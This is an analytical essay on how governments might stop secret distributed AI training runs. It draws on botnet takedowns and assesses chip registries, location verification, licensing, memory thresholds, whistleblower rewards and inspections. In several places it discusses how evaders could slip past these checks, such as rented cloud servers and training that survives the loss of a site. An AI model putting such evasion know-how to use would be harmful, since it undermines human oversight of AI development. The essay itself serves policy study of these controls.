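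GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had no single server for police to seize. Each infected machine kept a list of others and passed commands along. The FBI estimated that the network included between 500,000 and a million computers. In the spring of 2014, authorities from more than ten countries and several security companies sent false addresses to the infected machines, so that they connected to the investigators' servers instead of to one another. Within six weeks, researchers found a new version of the program circulating that no longer relied on the peer-to-peer network.

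Emotet was a larger, more conventional botnet that used several hundred servers around the world. Authorities from eight countries took control of the servers in January 2021. The police then used the botnet's update system to send infected computers a program that deleted Emotet in April. A new version appeared in November 2021 and spread at first through TrickBot, another botnet that was still running.

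Both operations suggest that a coordinated cutoff can work even when the machines are in many countries and have no central server. But both botnets came back in some form while people with the skills and motive to rebuild them were still free.

Shutting down a botnet is legally much easier than shutting down a training run on volunteers' computers, because breaking into computers is a crime in nearly every country and the victims usually want the program gone. In the United States, a single judge can authorize police to remotely access hacked computers in many districts at once, but only if the computers were damaged without permission. Volunteers who installed the training software on purpose are not victims, and might reinstall it after it is removed.

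A botnet that loses its machines can recover by infecting almost any office computer. A training run with a surviving checkpoint loses little work, but to resume it may need servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Blocking restarts is therefore more promising against a run like Covenant-72B than against a botnet, as long as the companies that rent out such servers cooperate. It is less promising against a run on home graphics cards.

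### Measures that need years

Governments could make future joint stops easier if they knew where the chips were and had a right to inspect them. Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

| Measure | Recommended | Burden on everyone else | Against states | Against private groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | Yes | Low | Medium | High |
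| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Very low | Low | High |
| Inspections at short notice | Yes | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Yes | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on bandwidth | No | Extreme | Low | High |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | No | Medium | Very low | Very low |

No measure gets a high rating against states. These ratings are judgments. Rahman simulated training runs and the effect of some limits on them, but did not test how often any measure would catch someone.

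A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it changes hands. Because distributed training is less efficient, an operator needs more chips than for an ordinary run and has more to hide from the registry. Location verification would check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends it a question and times the cryptographically signed answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after a time $t$ is at a distance of at most

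$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

An answer within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometers. That is often enough to identify the country, though not the building.

A chip's location doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, so Rahman goes too far in writing that location verification on enough chips would "preclude distributed training". Every peer in Covenant-72B could have reported its true location without revealing the training run. The registry would help authorities find the owners once they suspected a run, and a large group of chips that stopped reporting would be a warning.

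Two related proposals would control the chip directly. With offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a license that the authorities periodically renew. This could eventually stop machines in private homes or at an uncooperative host. The other proposal lets chips use fast connections only within an approved group. Rahman expects this to block the traffic that low-communication training depends on. But a limit on fast connections might not stop peers that exchange data through a storage company at an average of 12.5 megabits per second. Neither mechanism exists on current chips, and most chips already sold cannot be upgraded.

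Licensing also raises the strongest objection about power and privacy, because whoever issues the licenses could switch off a rival, a newspaper or a foreign hospital as easily as a dangerous run. A registry is milder, and Malaysia is already moving toward one. The Vanguard USA reports that the country will require data centers to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

The memory threshold is meant to close a gap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, which limits unregistered clusters to the computing power of 16 H100s but doesn't limit their memory. Fifty older A100 chips stay just below that limit but have 4,000 GB of fast memory, three times as much as 16 H100s, so they can train a much larger model. Rahman would also require registration of clusters with more than 1,280 GB. In the simulations, an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model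 of the same quality, and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. A month earlier, MIRI had said that the change nearly doubles the cost of training leading models in secret.

Rahman calls the extra burden minimal because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. But a server with eight of the newer B200s has about 1,440 GB and would have to be registered, as it already would be under the limit on computing power. As chips improve, a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary customers, and their number determines much of what the system costs.

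Whistleblower programs could start soonest, since they need no new hardware. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. A bill that has passed the Senate would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman argues that distributed training is especially exposed to whistleblowers because every site needs people to install and maintain the machines. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be 63% with 100 people and 10% with ten.

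MIRI's blog post claims that an evader would need tens of thousands of sites, all with visiting technicians. In Rahman's own simulations, a run needs 34 sites for $10^{25}$ FLOP and about 4,700 for $10^{26}$. An operator who rents servers needs hardly any technicians, because the cloud company's staff maintain the machines without knowing what they are used for. Someone who reports a state's secret run from inside that state may be beyond the reach of foreign protection, so Rahman rates whistleblower programs low against states.

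Challenge inspections are visits to a suspicious site at short notice. Rahman considers them useful because evidence at one site can expose the others. But asynchronous designs such as Decoupled DiLoCo keep training when they lose a site, so Rahman wants inspectors to coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network instead of going to one site after another. As with a joint cut, coordination matters because the first visit warns everyone else.

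The precedents for such inspections are weaker than Rahman suggests. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year, and the visits stopped in 2020. Rahman writes that the two countries inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. The visits took place at sites that both governments had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but no member is known to have demanded one since it took effect in 1997. At 18 visits a year, inspecting Rahman's 34 sites one by one would take almost two years.

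Rahman builds partly on Baker and colleagues, who proposed six largely independent layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), from security features in chips to whistleblowers and intelligence work, so that a cheater who gets past one layer will probably be caught by another. They acknowledge that much of the technology has yet to be built. They also had in mind rules for large-scale AI involving thousands of advanced chips, and a pooled run with 160 chips would be a much smaller target.

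None of these measures works in a country that refuses to take part, unless other countries control its supply of chips. The treaty MIRI supports would need the United States and China to lead it together. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so providers and governments trying to stop a training run together in the next few years will have to rely on contracts, ordinary criminal law and voluntary help from other governments.
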